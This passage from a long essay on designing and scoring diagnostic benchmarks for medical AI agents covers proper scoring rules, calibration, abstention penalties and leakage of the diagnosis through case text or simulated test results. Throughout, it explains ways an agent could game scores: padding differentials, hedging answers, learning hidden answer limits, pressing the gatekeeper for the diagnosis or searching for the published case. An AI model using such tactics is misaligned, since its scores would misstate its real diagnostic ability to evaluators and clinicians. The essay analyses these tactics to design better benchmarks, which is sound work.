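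Some patients have more than one disease. The woman with Erdheim-Chester disease in the printed SDBench episode also had diabetes insipidus and rheumatoid arthritis. Erdheim-Chester disease can cause diabetes insipidus, so an answer that named both should still get full marks. An answer that named Erdheim-Chester disease and rheumatoid arthritis would also be correct, but the judge could treat the arthritis as an unrelated addition and fail the answer.

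If two separate diseases explain a patient's symptoms, an agent that finds only one might score four or three, depending on how the reference diagnosis is worded and which disease the judge considers secondary.

An agent can also improve its chance of passing by making a single answer vaguer. Nori and colleagues mention "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" as two descriptions of the same condition that a judge should accept. Suppose an agent is sure that a patient has endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, but puts the chance of *Staphylococcus aureus* at 60%. If the judge treats the wrong bacterium as a major error, naming *S. aureus* gives the agent a 60% chance of passing. Leaving the bacterium out is safer, because an answer with a missing detail still scores four.

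This isn't necessarily bad, since an agent shouldn't give a more specific diagnosis than the evidence supports. But the choice of antibiotic depends on the bacterium, and an agent that always leaves out the uncertain part of a diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would settle it.

### How medical examiners limited the number of answers

After patient management problems fell out of favour, medical examiners developed a format that limits how much a candidate may write or select. Georges Bordage and Gordon Page introduced key features, the few steps in a case that are critical or that candidates are likely to get wrong. The Medical Council of Canada adopted key features for its licensing exam in 1992. The Council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) explain how examiners write and score the questions.

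In one example, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant comes to an emergency department with heavy vaginal bleeding but no pain. For the first question, candidates must give a single leading diagnosis. Placenta previa, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix, earns the point. A candidate who also lists a second diagnosis gets zero.

The next question lists 16 possible actions and tells candidates to select as many as are appropriate. The scoring key has a hidden limit of six, and anyone who selects more gets no points for the question, however good the choices are. One point is for avoiding a pelvic examination, because it could cause fatal bleeding. This format penalises both shotgun testing and harmful orders without assigning a monetary cost to either.

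Other questions allow several diagnoses. For a case of knee pain, an examiner might ask for a differential but give credit only for septic arthritis, a joint infection that inexperienced doctors often miss. Examiners can then reward candidates for considering a dangerous disease even when it isn't the most likely one, which they can't do if they require a single diagnosis.

A limit above one still allows some padding. The Medical Council of Canada tells candidates that wrong answers are not penalized as long as they stay within the limit. In its sample question about a girl with a tremor and unexplained weight loss, candidates may choose up to three tests. Choosing the thyroid hormone test earns the point, with or without two others, but choosing a fourth test reduces the score to zero. As with top-k accuracy, an uncertain candidate does best by choosing as many answers as the limit allows.

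The exam also has rules for the two ways of hedging within an entry. According to a transcript of advice to candidates published by GoTranscript, two answers on one line count as two, so writing "A or B" breaks a limit of one. Under the Council's own instructions, a term with no inherent meaning is incorrect unless the candidate specifies what it refers to.

Studies of key-features exams have found their scores fairly reliable. The *Guidelines* put reliability at about 0.70 for a 32-case exam lasting three and a half hours, where 1 means perfectly consistent results. Candidates could finish only about ten patient management problems in the same time. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* reviews earlier work and gives reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9 for exams of 25 to 40 cases.

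Examiners also seem to agree on what the key features are. In a 1995 study, directors of clinical training across Canada endorsed 92% of the steps the exam committee had identified. A study in 2000 found that questions requiring a written answer separated strong from weak candidates better than menus did, especially near the pass mark. One likely reason is that weaker candidates see answers on a menu that they wouldn't have thought of.

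None of these findings isolates the effect of limiting the number of answers, because key-features exams also differ from the older format in other ways, including using shorter cases and scoring a narrower set of items. To find out how much the limit contributes, examiners would have to give similar candidates the same questions with and without it.

Canada's main licensing exam no longer uses the format. The Council switched to using only multiple-choice questions in April 2025, according to *What MCQ banks cannot prepare you for in MCCQE Part I*, an article from the exam-preparation company iatroX.

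A benchmark could easily copy most of these rules, since software can count entries and reject any answer that exceeds the limit. The hidden limit would be harder to copy. A candidate usually sits the exam once and can't discover that the limit is six, but a model that trains on thousands of cases could learn to order exactly six tests for every patient. Developers who tune a scaffold against the score could also find the limit by trial and error.

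## Scoring the probabilities an agent states

Accepting only one diagnosis hides how sure the agent is. A benchmark could instead ask for a probability for every disease the agent considers possible, and score the probabilities together. It could then let the agent list as many diseases as it liked, because any probability the agent gives to one disease has to come from the others.

### Why honest probabilities score best

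A scoring rule turns the stated probabilities and the reference diagnosis into a number, and for the rules below a lower number is better. A rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probabilities it believes. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse expected score.

Let q_d be the probability the agent states for disease d, and y the reference diagnosis. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

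Brier score = Σ_d (q_d − 1[d = y])²

logarithmic loss = −ln q_y

Some researchers write the Brier score so that higher is better. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), for example, uses 2q_y − Σ_d q_d², which equals 1 minus the score above.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Let p_d be the probability the agent really believes. The expected value of the term for disease d is

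p_d(1 − q_d)² + (1 − p_d)q_d² = (q_d − p_d)² + p_d(1 − p_d)

The agent's choice of q_d affects only the squared difference, which is smallest when q_d = p_d. Under the logarithmic loss, stating q instead of p adds Σ_d p_d ln(p_d / q_d) to the expected loss. Because ln x ≤ x − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p.

The table applies both rules to the five-disease example before any tests.

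| Probabilities stated for A to E | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 (honest) | 0.675 | 1.33 |
| 0.20 for each | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| 1 for A, 0 for the rest | 1.00 | infinite |

The last agent's logarithmic loss is infinite because half the time it gives the true disease a probability of zero. A benchmark that used this rule would need to cap the loss, or one overconfident answer could make an agent's average loss infinite.

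Unlike top-k accuracy, both rules penalize padding. After a positive scan, only disease A remains, so an honest agent gives it a probability of 1 and gets a perfect score of 0. An agent that keeps 0.05 on each of the other four diseases gets a Brier score of 0.05 and a logarithmic loss of 0.22.

However, the Brier score penalizes small amounts of padding only lightly. If an agent takes 0.10 from A before any tests and spreads it over five diseases the patient can't have, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.012, while its expected logarithmic loss worsens by 0.11.

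### Extra tests still pay

Neither rule accounts for the cost of tests. The $400 scan improves the expected Brier score from 0.675 to 0.35, and further tests can't make the expected score worse, as with accuracy.

A proper score can reward a test that doesn't improve expected accuracy. Suppose a blood test moves the probability of A to either 0.60 or 0.40, with equal chance, and the other four diseases keep their relative proportions. A is still the best single answer either way, so expected accuracy stays at 0.50, but the expected Brier score improves to 0.662.

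This is partly good, because the agent now gets some credit for a test that rules out disease E, which is unlikely but may be deadly, even if the test doesn't change the leading diagnosis. But the score doesn't depend on how dangerous E is, and the benchmark would still have to penalize tests to discourage shotgun testing.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if the diseases to which it gives a probability of 20% turn out to be the right diagnosis 20% of the time. An agent can be well calibrated without being useful. If the five diseases occur among a benchmark's cases in the proportions 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, an agent that states those numbers for every patient, without reading the case, will be perfectly calibrated. But it will lack discrimination, the ability to tell one patient from another.

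The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort an agent's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The agent that never reads the case has an error of zero, so a benchmark that ranked agents by this measure would reward them for not reading it.

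The Brier score avoids this, and, as *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image models, points out, it needs no bins. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how varied the cases are, and in the example it is 0.675. Resolution measures how well the agent's probabilities distinguish patients with different outcomes. The agent that reports base rates has a resolution of zero and scores 0.675. An agent that orders the scan and reports honestly has a resolution of 0.325 and scores 0.35.

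The two qualities can also come apart in real systems. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis that combines a language model with conventional machine learning. Its developers rescaled its probabilities without changing their order. The Brier score improved from 0.118 to 0.046 in the internal group of patients and from 0.150 to 0.140 in a separate group from Düsseldorf, although the system ranked patients exactly as before. (These scores use a single yes-or-no probability, so they aren't comparable with the 0.675 above.)

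### How well calibrated current models are

Recent measurements suggest that good calibration on one medical task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compared models on specialist examination questions and on 52 diagnostic vignettes. Jev, one of a class of models that return a probability with each answer, gave probabilities close to the observed frequencies on the examination questions but was overconfident on the vignettes. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the examination questions, but its probabilities were the best in that class at separating right from wrong answers on the vignettes. A third model, Clef, had the lowest calibration error on the vignettes but was rarely confident enough in its answers for anyone to act on them.

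GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model that the study used for comparison, did better. Every answer it gave a probability of at least 0.90 was correct, and these answers covered almost all the examination questions and 44% of the vignettes (about 23). However, getting all 23 vignettes right is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested five models on 135 decisions about what to do next for a patient, not on diagnoses. The scores show how a proper scoring rule can change how models rank.

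| | Brier score (lower is better) | Quality of the chosen action, macro-F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.610 | 0.461 |
| Base rates from other cases | 0.730 | – |
| Even spread | 0.750 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.793 | 0.416 |

Jev had the best Brier score of the five models but ranked fourth on choice of action, where GPT Sol ranked first with 0.564. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose better actions than a policy that ignores the patient, but its stated probabilities had a worse Brier score than assigning equal probability to every option. That last difference may be due to chance because there were so few decisions.

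*Aletheia* (2026), a small model designed to work offline in poorly equipped clinics, had an expected calibration error of 0.275, which means its stated probabilities were off by an average of 27.5 percentage points. The error was largest for critical conditions, where calibration matters most. Its developers blame training data that was mostly synthetic and included no probabilities checked by doctors.

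None of this is evidence of gaming. Overconfidence lowers a model's own score under a proper rule, so these are ordinary mistakes.

Researchers can also read probabilities from the model directly instead of asking for them. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each candidate diagnosis at each step of a case, then scales the results to add up to one. This method needs a fixed list of candidates and access to the model's internal probabilities. It may also overstate a model's confidence if the model reasons before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that a model's probability for the words of its answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, because the model had usually settled on that answer earlier in its reasoning.

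### When diagnoses overlap

The proof above assumes a fixed list on which exactly one disease is correct, but free-text diagnoses can overlap. If A, B and C are all lymphomas, an agent can honestly state probabilities of 0.85 for "lymphoma" and 0.50 for A, which add up to more than one. If the patient has A, the judge must decide whether to credit one entry or both.

Vague entries are a bigger problem, because a proper scoring rule does not protect against a lenient judge. Suppose the judge accepts "lymphoma" for any of the three, and the agent states 0.85 for lymphoma, 0.10 for D and 0.05 for E. Its expected Brier score is 0.265, which is better than both the 0.675 it would get for naming all five diseases and the 0.35 it would get by ordering the scan.

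The simplest solution is to give the agent the options. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) trains models to state a probability for every option in multiple-choice questions, including medical ones. But an agent that chooses from a list doesn't have to come up with the diagnosis itself. It also can't say that the right answer is missing, as *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* points out.

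*DDX-TRACE* (2026) lets models write a differential of four diagnoses and scales their probabilities to add up to one, so they can't express that doubt either. Even models that listed a plausible diagnosis often gave too much probability to poor alternatives. To measure calibration, the benchmark compares the highest probability with a graded score for the diagnosis rather than with whether the diagnosis was right. In the earlier example of partial credit for the right organ, naming A earns 0.87 points on average, so with a graded score as the target, an agent would do best to state 0.87 for a disease it considers only 50% likely.

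Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, treat each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question. For a list of K diagnoses,

Multi-Brier score = (1/K) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − 1[diagnosis i is correct])²

The probabilities no longer need to add up to one when several answers can be correct, so overlapping entries cause no problem. However, the score covers only the diseases the agent chose to list, so the agent can improve its score by listing diseases it knows are wrong.

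| List of three | Multi-Brier score | Correct diagnoses expected | Correct diagnoses minus Multi-Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.50, B at 0.20, C at 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| A at 0.50, two impossible diseases at 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Puri and colleagues use the last column as their training reward, which removes the second list's advantage. A benchmark that reported only the Multi-Brier score would reward that list.

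Another approach is to match free text to standard disease concepts. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) have a language model grade each match as full, core, partial or absent, and check it against three disease catalogues. Each diagnosis can match only one reference condition. They score diagnoses without probabilities, but a benchmark could use the same matching to determine which entry should receive the credit.

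To close the remaining gaps, a benchmark could credit only the most specific matching entry, reject entries broader than a single disease, and treat a disease missing from the list as having a probability of zero. It must never count an entry such as "something else" as correct, because an agent could then name no diseases, put all its probability on that entry, and get a perfect score.

### Training models to state honest confidence

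Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the usual training reward for correct answers. With "correct" equal to 1 or 0 and q the model's stated confidence in its answer,

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A model that assigns its answer a probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. That expected reward is p², which increases with p, so the model should also choose the most probable answer. In the example, A earns 0.25 on average and B earns 0.04.

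Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier training methods, which rewarded only calibration, were open to this. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic loss brings the problem back. Naming A with a confidence of 0.50 would then earn an average of −0.19, while naming an impossible disease with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

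Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was trained on general-knowledge questions with some of the supporting text removed. It was then tested on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
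| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, and adding the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error on them without reducing accuracy. Instructions alone helped much less. Telling the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even the best model had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, where its confidence in competing answers often added up to more than one.

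Puri and colleagues applied the method to diagnosis. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients, to give three diagnoses with a confidence for each. The calibration error for the first diagnosis was 0.16 without the Brier term and 0.01 with it. The model received each full case at the start and ordered no tests. A diagnosis counted as correct if it appeared anywhere on the reference differential, so the confidence doesn't measure how likely the patient is to have that disease.

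Asking for a list lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis, which was correct in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a model trained to give a single answer with a calibrated confidence.

In a published example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30, even though it had reasoned that bronchitis was less likely than pneumonia. The three probabilities also add up to exactly one, which leaves no room for any other disease. Puri and colleagues blame this habit for poor calibration on general-knowledge questions, where the right answer was often missing from all three guesses. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer.

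### Declining to answer

An agent that may decline to answer gives a rough indication of its confidence. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining earns nothing. An agent with a probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Plain accuracy sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so it encourages guessing. To make agents answer only when their confidence is above t, the benchmark has to deduct t / (1 − t) points for each error. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

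Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this threshold in each question's instructions. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", which they think helps explain why models keep making confident false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*, calls a test that states its penalties an "open rubric" evaluation. With such a test, researchers can change the penalty and check whether the model declines more often.

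With a threshold of 75%, an agent in the five-disease example should decline before any tests, because naming A would lose an average of one point. After the scan, it should name A if the result is positive and decline if negative, for an average of 0.50 points. The scan is therefore worth 0.50 points, compared with 0.20 under plain accuracy. Penalising errors gives an agent more reason to order tests, as proper scoring rules also can.

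Multiplying the threshold score by 1 − t and averaging it over every threshold t from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues use. After the multiplication, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. An agent with confidence q answers at every threshold below q, so it averages q − q²/2 when it is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong.

An agent can also decline to answer until it knows more. In MediQ, an interactive benchmark that Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent decides at each turn whether to answer a medical question or ask the patient for more information. Telling language models to ask questions made their answers worse. Having them estimate their confidence, and ask another question if it was low, improved accuracy by a little over 20%. Abstaining helped the agent gather evidence, but the final score was still plain accuracy.

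Zhan and colleagues reward their agent during training for handing some cases to a human.

| Outcome | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | Up to 1 |
| Wrong diagnosis after a workup | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis without a workup | −0.05 |
| Deferral on a case labelled "out of knowledge" | 0.15, rising to 0.45 |
| The same deferral on any other case | −0.05 |

A case gets the "out of knowledge" label if two Qwen models failed to solve it in 20 attempts, half of them with access to medical literature. If u is the probability that a case has this label, deferring late in training earns an average of 0.50u − 0.05 points. An agent that is sure a case has the label should diagnose it only if it has at least a 45% chance of being right and can earn full credit. But only 15% of the training tasks have the label. An agent that couldn't recognise them would expect 0.025 points from deferring,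 so it should diagnose almost every case, however unsure it is.

The reward therefore trains the agent to recognise cases that other models found impossible rather than to report its own doubt. If the agent recognises that a case lacks the label, it should always guess after a workup, because deferring loses 0.05 points and a wrong diagnosis loses none.

The main evaluation gives no credit for deferring. On the test cases the earlier models had failed, the trained agent was right 10.2% of the time, so guessing raises its accuracy even though deferring would earn a higher training reward.

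The agent was also supposed to hand over a case if the image showed the wrong body part or came from the wrong type of scan. Detecting this earned up to 0.90 points in training, but reinforcement learning reduced the agent's detection of wrong body parts from 73.3% to 52.6%, while false alarms fell from 3.9% to 2.2%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the agent learned little about either fault alone because many training images had both.

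### Confidence in medical examinations

Medical schools have scored students' confidence in their answers for decades. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, introduced certainty-based marking in the 1990s. Students choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer.

| Certainty | Mark if correct | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
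| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The marks set the boundaries between certainty levels. At 80%, for instance, medium and high certainty both earn an average of 1.2 marks. A student who thinks answer A has a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 marks at low certainty and −1.5 at high certainty, so overstating certainty lowers the expected mark. A wrong answer at low certainty loses no marks, so students have no reason to leave a question blank. Gardner-Medwin reported that these marks were more reliable than a simple count of correct answers. A benchmark could easily copy the scheme, since an agent would only have to add "low", "medium" or "high" to its diagnosis.

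Script concordance tests, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed for medical education, also have candidates report strength of belief but score it differently. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates on a scale from −2 to +2 how the finding changes the probability of the diagnosis. A panel of experts answers the same questions. The experts' most common answer earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them.

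In 2013 Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage reported that candidates could raise their scores by choosing answers near the middle of the scale. For example, suppose that when a finding supports the diagnosis, three of ten experts choose 0, five choose +1 and two choose +2, and that the signs reverse when the finding counts against it. An answer of 0 earns 0.6 either way. An answer of +1 earns 1 if the finding supports the diagnosis and 0 if it counts against it, so a candidate should choose 0 unless they are more than 60% sure of the direction. A candidate who correctly considers a finding decisive and answers +2 earns only 0.4.

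Candidates therefore earn marks for predicting the panel, even when that means misreporting their own beliefs. A diagnostic benchmark that rewarded matching a panel's stated confidence would have the same flaw, and a model trained on it could learn to give middling answers in every case.

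## Getting the answer from the case text or the simulator

Cost penalties, single-diagnosis requirements and probability scoring are designed for agents that learn about the patient from clinical evidence. An agent that gets the reference diagnosis some other way can get an excellent score under any of these rules. The answer can come from the simulator, the case text, the model's training data or the web, and each route needs its own safeguard.

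### Why a leaked answer scores well under every rule

Suppose an agent in the five-disease example learns the answer from a careless phrase in the opening summary. It names the disease at once, orders no tests and gives its diagnosis a probability of 1. The table compares this agent with an honest one that orders the $400 scan.

| Scoring rule | Agent that orders the scan | Agent with the leaked answer |
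|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy minus cost, V = $10,000 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0 |
| 75% threshold, agent may decline | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These rules use only the diagnosis, the cost of the tests and the stated probabilities. An agent that finds the answer in the case text or the simulator can submit the correct diagnosis with high confidence and no tests. An outstanding doctor who recognised the disease from the history alone would submit the same thing, so any such rule that rewards the doctor must reward the agent equally.

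Penalising the cost of tests makes the leak more valuable, raising its benefit from 0.30 points under plain accuracy to 0.34, because the agent also saves the price of the scan. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards well-founded confidence, and an agent that has read the answer has good grounds for confidence. Comparing the workup with a reference list would catch an agent that orders nothing, but an agent that knows the disease can pass this check by ordering the tests that textbooks recommend for it.

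Researchers can test for a leak by running the same agent on two versions of each case, one with the suspected leak removed. They keep the scoring rule the same and check whether the score is lower on that version.

Much leakage is accidental, with the answer or a strong hint left in the case text. This can inflate every agent's score, and only the benchmark's designers can fix it. An agent can also go looking for the answer, by pressing the gatekeeper for the diagnosis or searching for the published case. Reviewers can see this in a transcript without guessing at the agent's motives.

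### Gatekeepers that know the diagnosis

The gatekeeper in SDBench, OpenAI's o4-mini, could give the answer away by naming the disease or by volunteering a telling detail. Physicians devised rules to prevent this. The gatekeeper must:

- reveal only what a doctor could learn from the particular question or test;
- refuse to interpret results, give diagnostic impressions or offer hints;
- hold back scans until the agent orders them;
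- hold back any finding that proves a disease by itself until the agent requests the exact test that would show it;
- refuse vague or very broad requests.

Nori and colleagues asked a panel of physicians to review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, including some with invented findings. The physicians looked for clues to the diagnosis, results the agent hadn't ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had revealed the diagnosis.

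This is good evidence that leaks are rare, but each case involves many replies. If the 508 were a random sample, a true leak rate of up to about 0.6% per reply could still have produced none. The physicians who took the test averaged 13.8 requests per case, so at that rate about one case in 13 would contain a leak. The review also doesn't show how the gatekeeper would respond to an agent that tried to extract the diagnosis. Researchers could test this by instructing an agent to try and counting how often it succeeds.

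*ClinDEF* (2025), another simulated diagnostic benchmark, checked whole cases for leaks. Five clinicians reviewed the same 200 cases and found that in 99.0% of them, the models playing the patient and the examiner did not leak the diagnosis. The clinicians were looking for direct disclosure, so they might not have counted a strong hint.

Designers can also withhold the diagnosis from the model that talks to the agent. In AgentClinic, the model playing the patient is given the symptoms and medical history but not the disease. *ClinVerse* (2026) splits the simulated patient into two parts. One talks to the agent and has only the information a patient could report, while the other holds the full record and passes information to authorised roles such as the laboratory. A patient model that isn't given the diagnosis can't reveal it, but test results can still contain hints if the model that supplies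 them uses the full record.

### Tests with no result on file

A simulator built from a real case has no result for a test the doctors never ordered. A reply of "not available" therefore suggests that the doctors had no reason to order that test.

Suppose doctors order a certain antibody test for 90% of patients who turn out to have disease A and for 30% of the others. If the simulator returns "not available", the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.125 and disease B becomes the most likely diagnosis at 0.35, so the agent changes its diagnosis without seeing a test result. Knowing only whether each patient had a result would raise expected accuracy from 0.50 to 0.59.

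In pilot studies by Nori and colleagues, physicians and models often asked for details that weren't in the published case. From the reply "Not Available", they could tell that they had departed from the original doctors' investigation. The reply also discouraged reasonable alternative lines of investigation. The gatekeeper now invents a plausible result and doesn't mark it as invented.

The environment in *MedAction* still gives this clue, as does VivaBench for scans. The *CDPR* training reward goes further, because an agent can avoid the deduction for unavailable tests by learning to predict what the original doctors ordered. Those orders depended partly on what the doctors already suspected. Accuracy fell slightly without the deduction, which would fit an agent using this information but could also be due to chance.

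AgentClinic handles missing results differently. The instructions in its public code allow the model that returns test results to answer "NORMAL READINGS" if the requested result isn't in its data. The agent can't tell these invented normal results from real ones. But abnormal results have to come from the case, so an agent that orders many tests can treat any abnormal result as a clue, with few of the false positives it would get in a hospital.

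### Results composed to fit the diagnosis

A simulator that invents test results needs some information about what is wrong with the patient. If it always returns the textbook result for the disease, an ordinary test becomes decisive. If a real test is positive in 80% of patients with disease A and 20% of the others, an agent that orders it has an expected accuracy of 0.56. If the simulator instead returns a positive result for every patient with A and a negative one for everyone else, the same test raises accuracy to 0.70, the same as with the perfect $400 scan.

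RAGES, the simulator that Hua and colleagues built for pathology cases, works from the reference diagnosis. It first reuses any results in the case report. For the rest, it looks up the disease in a database that links 1,629 diseases to 465 tissue markers and gives the probability of each result. A language model then writes the results from this information and the diagnosis. RAGES also drops some low-confidence results at random to imitate failed tests. Hua and colleagues report that 84.8% of its results were correct, but the results could still be too neat, because a simulator that always returns the most typical result will often be correct.

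*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* trained DiagAgent with DiagGym, a simulator that also receives the final diagnosis, which the agent is not given. DiagGym's developers trained it to reproduce the results in 114,239 hospital records, which included many patients whose results were not typical of their disease. Its simulated numerical results still varied a little less than the real ones (normalised variance of 4.65 compared with 5.31).

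In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) tested whether a simulator's results reveal more about the diagnosis when the simulator is given it. Using emergency admissions to one American hospital, they trained a simple statistical model to guess from real laboratory results which of 50 disease groups each patient belonged to. Several simulators then generated laboratory results for 460 patients, with and without the diagnosis in their input. If the diagnosis was leaking into the results, the statistical model should have guessed better when the simulator had been given it.

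Giving the simulator the diagnosis raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and it made no measurable difference for gatekeepers modelled on the one in SDBench. The simulated results were also less informative about the disease than real ones. Zhu and colleagues measured how much more probability the statistical model gave the true disease group than it would by chance. The gatekeepers' results yielded 16% to 32% of the figure for real results, and DiagGym's yielded 72%. A more flexible statistical model raised the gatekeepers' share to between 43% and 62%, still below DiagGym's.

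The fear of overly neat results therefore looks mostly unfounded for laboratory tests, but one later analysis suggests otherwise. Zhu and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter agent on 175 patients selected for having the kinds of disease that laboratory tests usually establish. The agent included the right disease in its top five diagnoses 8.0 percentage points more often with the gatekeeper's results than with real ones.

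The gatekeeper's tendency to replace unusual results with typical ones may explain this. In cases where the patient's real result was normal but the disease usually produces an abnormal one, the gatekeeper returned an abnormal result 61% of the time when given the history and diagnosis, and 39% of the time when given only the patient's sex and main complaint. The researchers chose this subset after their planned tests had found nothing, so the result needs repeating.

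The study also included no commercial model such as o4-mini and covered only laboratory results, and both gaps matter for SDBench. Scans and biopsies come with written reports, and a gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis could easily word a report so that it hints at the answer. The invented biopsy report and X-ray findings in the Erdheim-Chester case carry this risk. MAI-DxO still had to choose those tests, but a model with access to the answer wrote the results.

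An agent trained in such a simulator could learn to rely on its quirks. DiagAgent's developers therefore also tested it without the simulator, on recorded cases from outside its training source, where it made one decision at a time. It diagnosed 92.57% of them correctly, compared with 87.06% for GPT-4o. This suggests that most of what it learned didn't depend on the simulator, although hints in the case text could have helped both models.

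### Case text written after the diagnosis was known

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect in the text that the agent reads at the start. Many benchmarks take this text from discharge summaries, which doctors write when the patient leaves hospital, usually after the diagnosis is known. The researchers prepared four descriptions of each of 1,053 patients and asked four language models to choose among the 50 disease groups.

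| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Nurse's triage record, with medical history from before the admission | 25.4% |
| Summary by a language model, in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| Patient history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing the name of the disease doesn't solve the problem. A filter had already rejected 34.6% of the benchmark-style summaries for stating the diagnosis. Deleting the remaining diagnostic terms from every version lowered accuracy on each by three to five points but left the gaps between versions unchanged.

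The remaining clues are mostly ordinary clinical words. "Melena", for example, means black stools that contain digested blood, and it strongly suggests bleeding in the gut. A patient might well report black stools on arrival, but a doctor who already knows about the bleeding is more likely to include them in a short history and leave out an unrelated complaint, such as a sore knee.

The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the triage version also lacks details that a doctor would have learned by asking. The hospital's database has no notes from the emergency doctor's first conversation with the patient. For the summaries, the gap shrank from 14 points to 11 when Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on other patients from the same hospital, and a differently worded prompt also reduced it.

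Agents that could order tests had the same advantage. Six of them scored an average of 7.2 points higher when they started from the summary instead of the triage version, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. Their ranking barely changed. On this evidence, a benchmark with leaky case text can still show which agent is better, but its scores overstate how well the agents would do with a newly arrived patient.

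The *New England Journal* cases have the same weakness, because the people who write them know the answer. One SDBench vignette describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure, cloudy areas on his lung scan and a high hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Hantavirus occurs in Argentina and can cause all of these findings, so an agent that knows this has a strong lead before it asks a question. A doctor at the bedside would first have had to sort through dozens of other facts.

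The DiagGym team removed cases in which the discharge diagnosis already appeared in the patient's history, often because another hospital had made it. This is sensible but addresses only the most obvious leaks. Zhu and colleagues recommend building the opening text from information recorded when the patient arrived. Where that isn't possible, a benchmark can publish a second score based on such information to show how much the later text helps.

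### Doctors' opinions and unnecessary images

Medical records also contain doctors' opinions. A referral letter may mention a suspected lymphoma, and a published case often includes a specialist's full differential. An agent that sees this text can repeat the diagnosis without working it out.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 *New England Journal* cases, first with the case alone and then with an expert's differential and suggested next steps added. The expert's list always included the correct diagnosis. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis, but the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after seeing the expert's list.

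Some of this improvement may be real, since a good colleague's reasoning can draw attention to an overlooked finding. Lopez and colleagues say better reasoning is hard to separate from simple repetition. But the models also adopted much more of the expert's list. The share of runs in which at least three of their diagnoses matched the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

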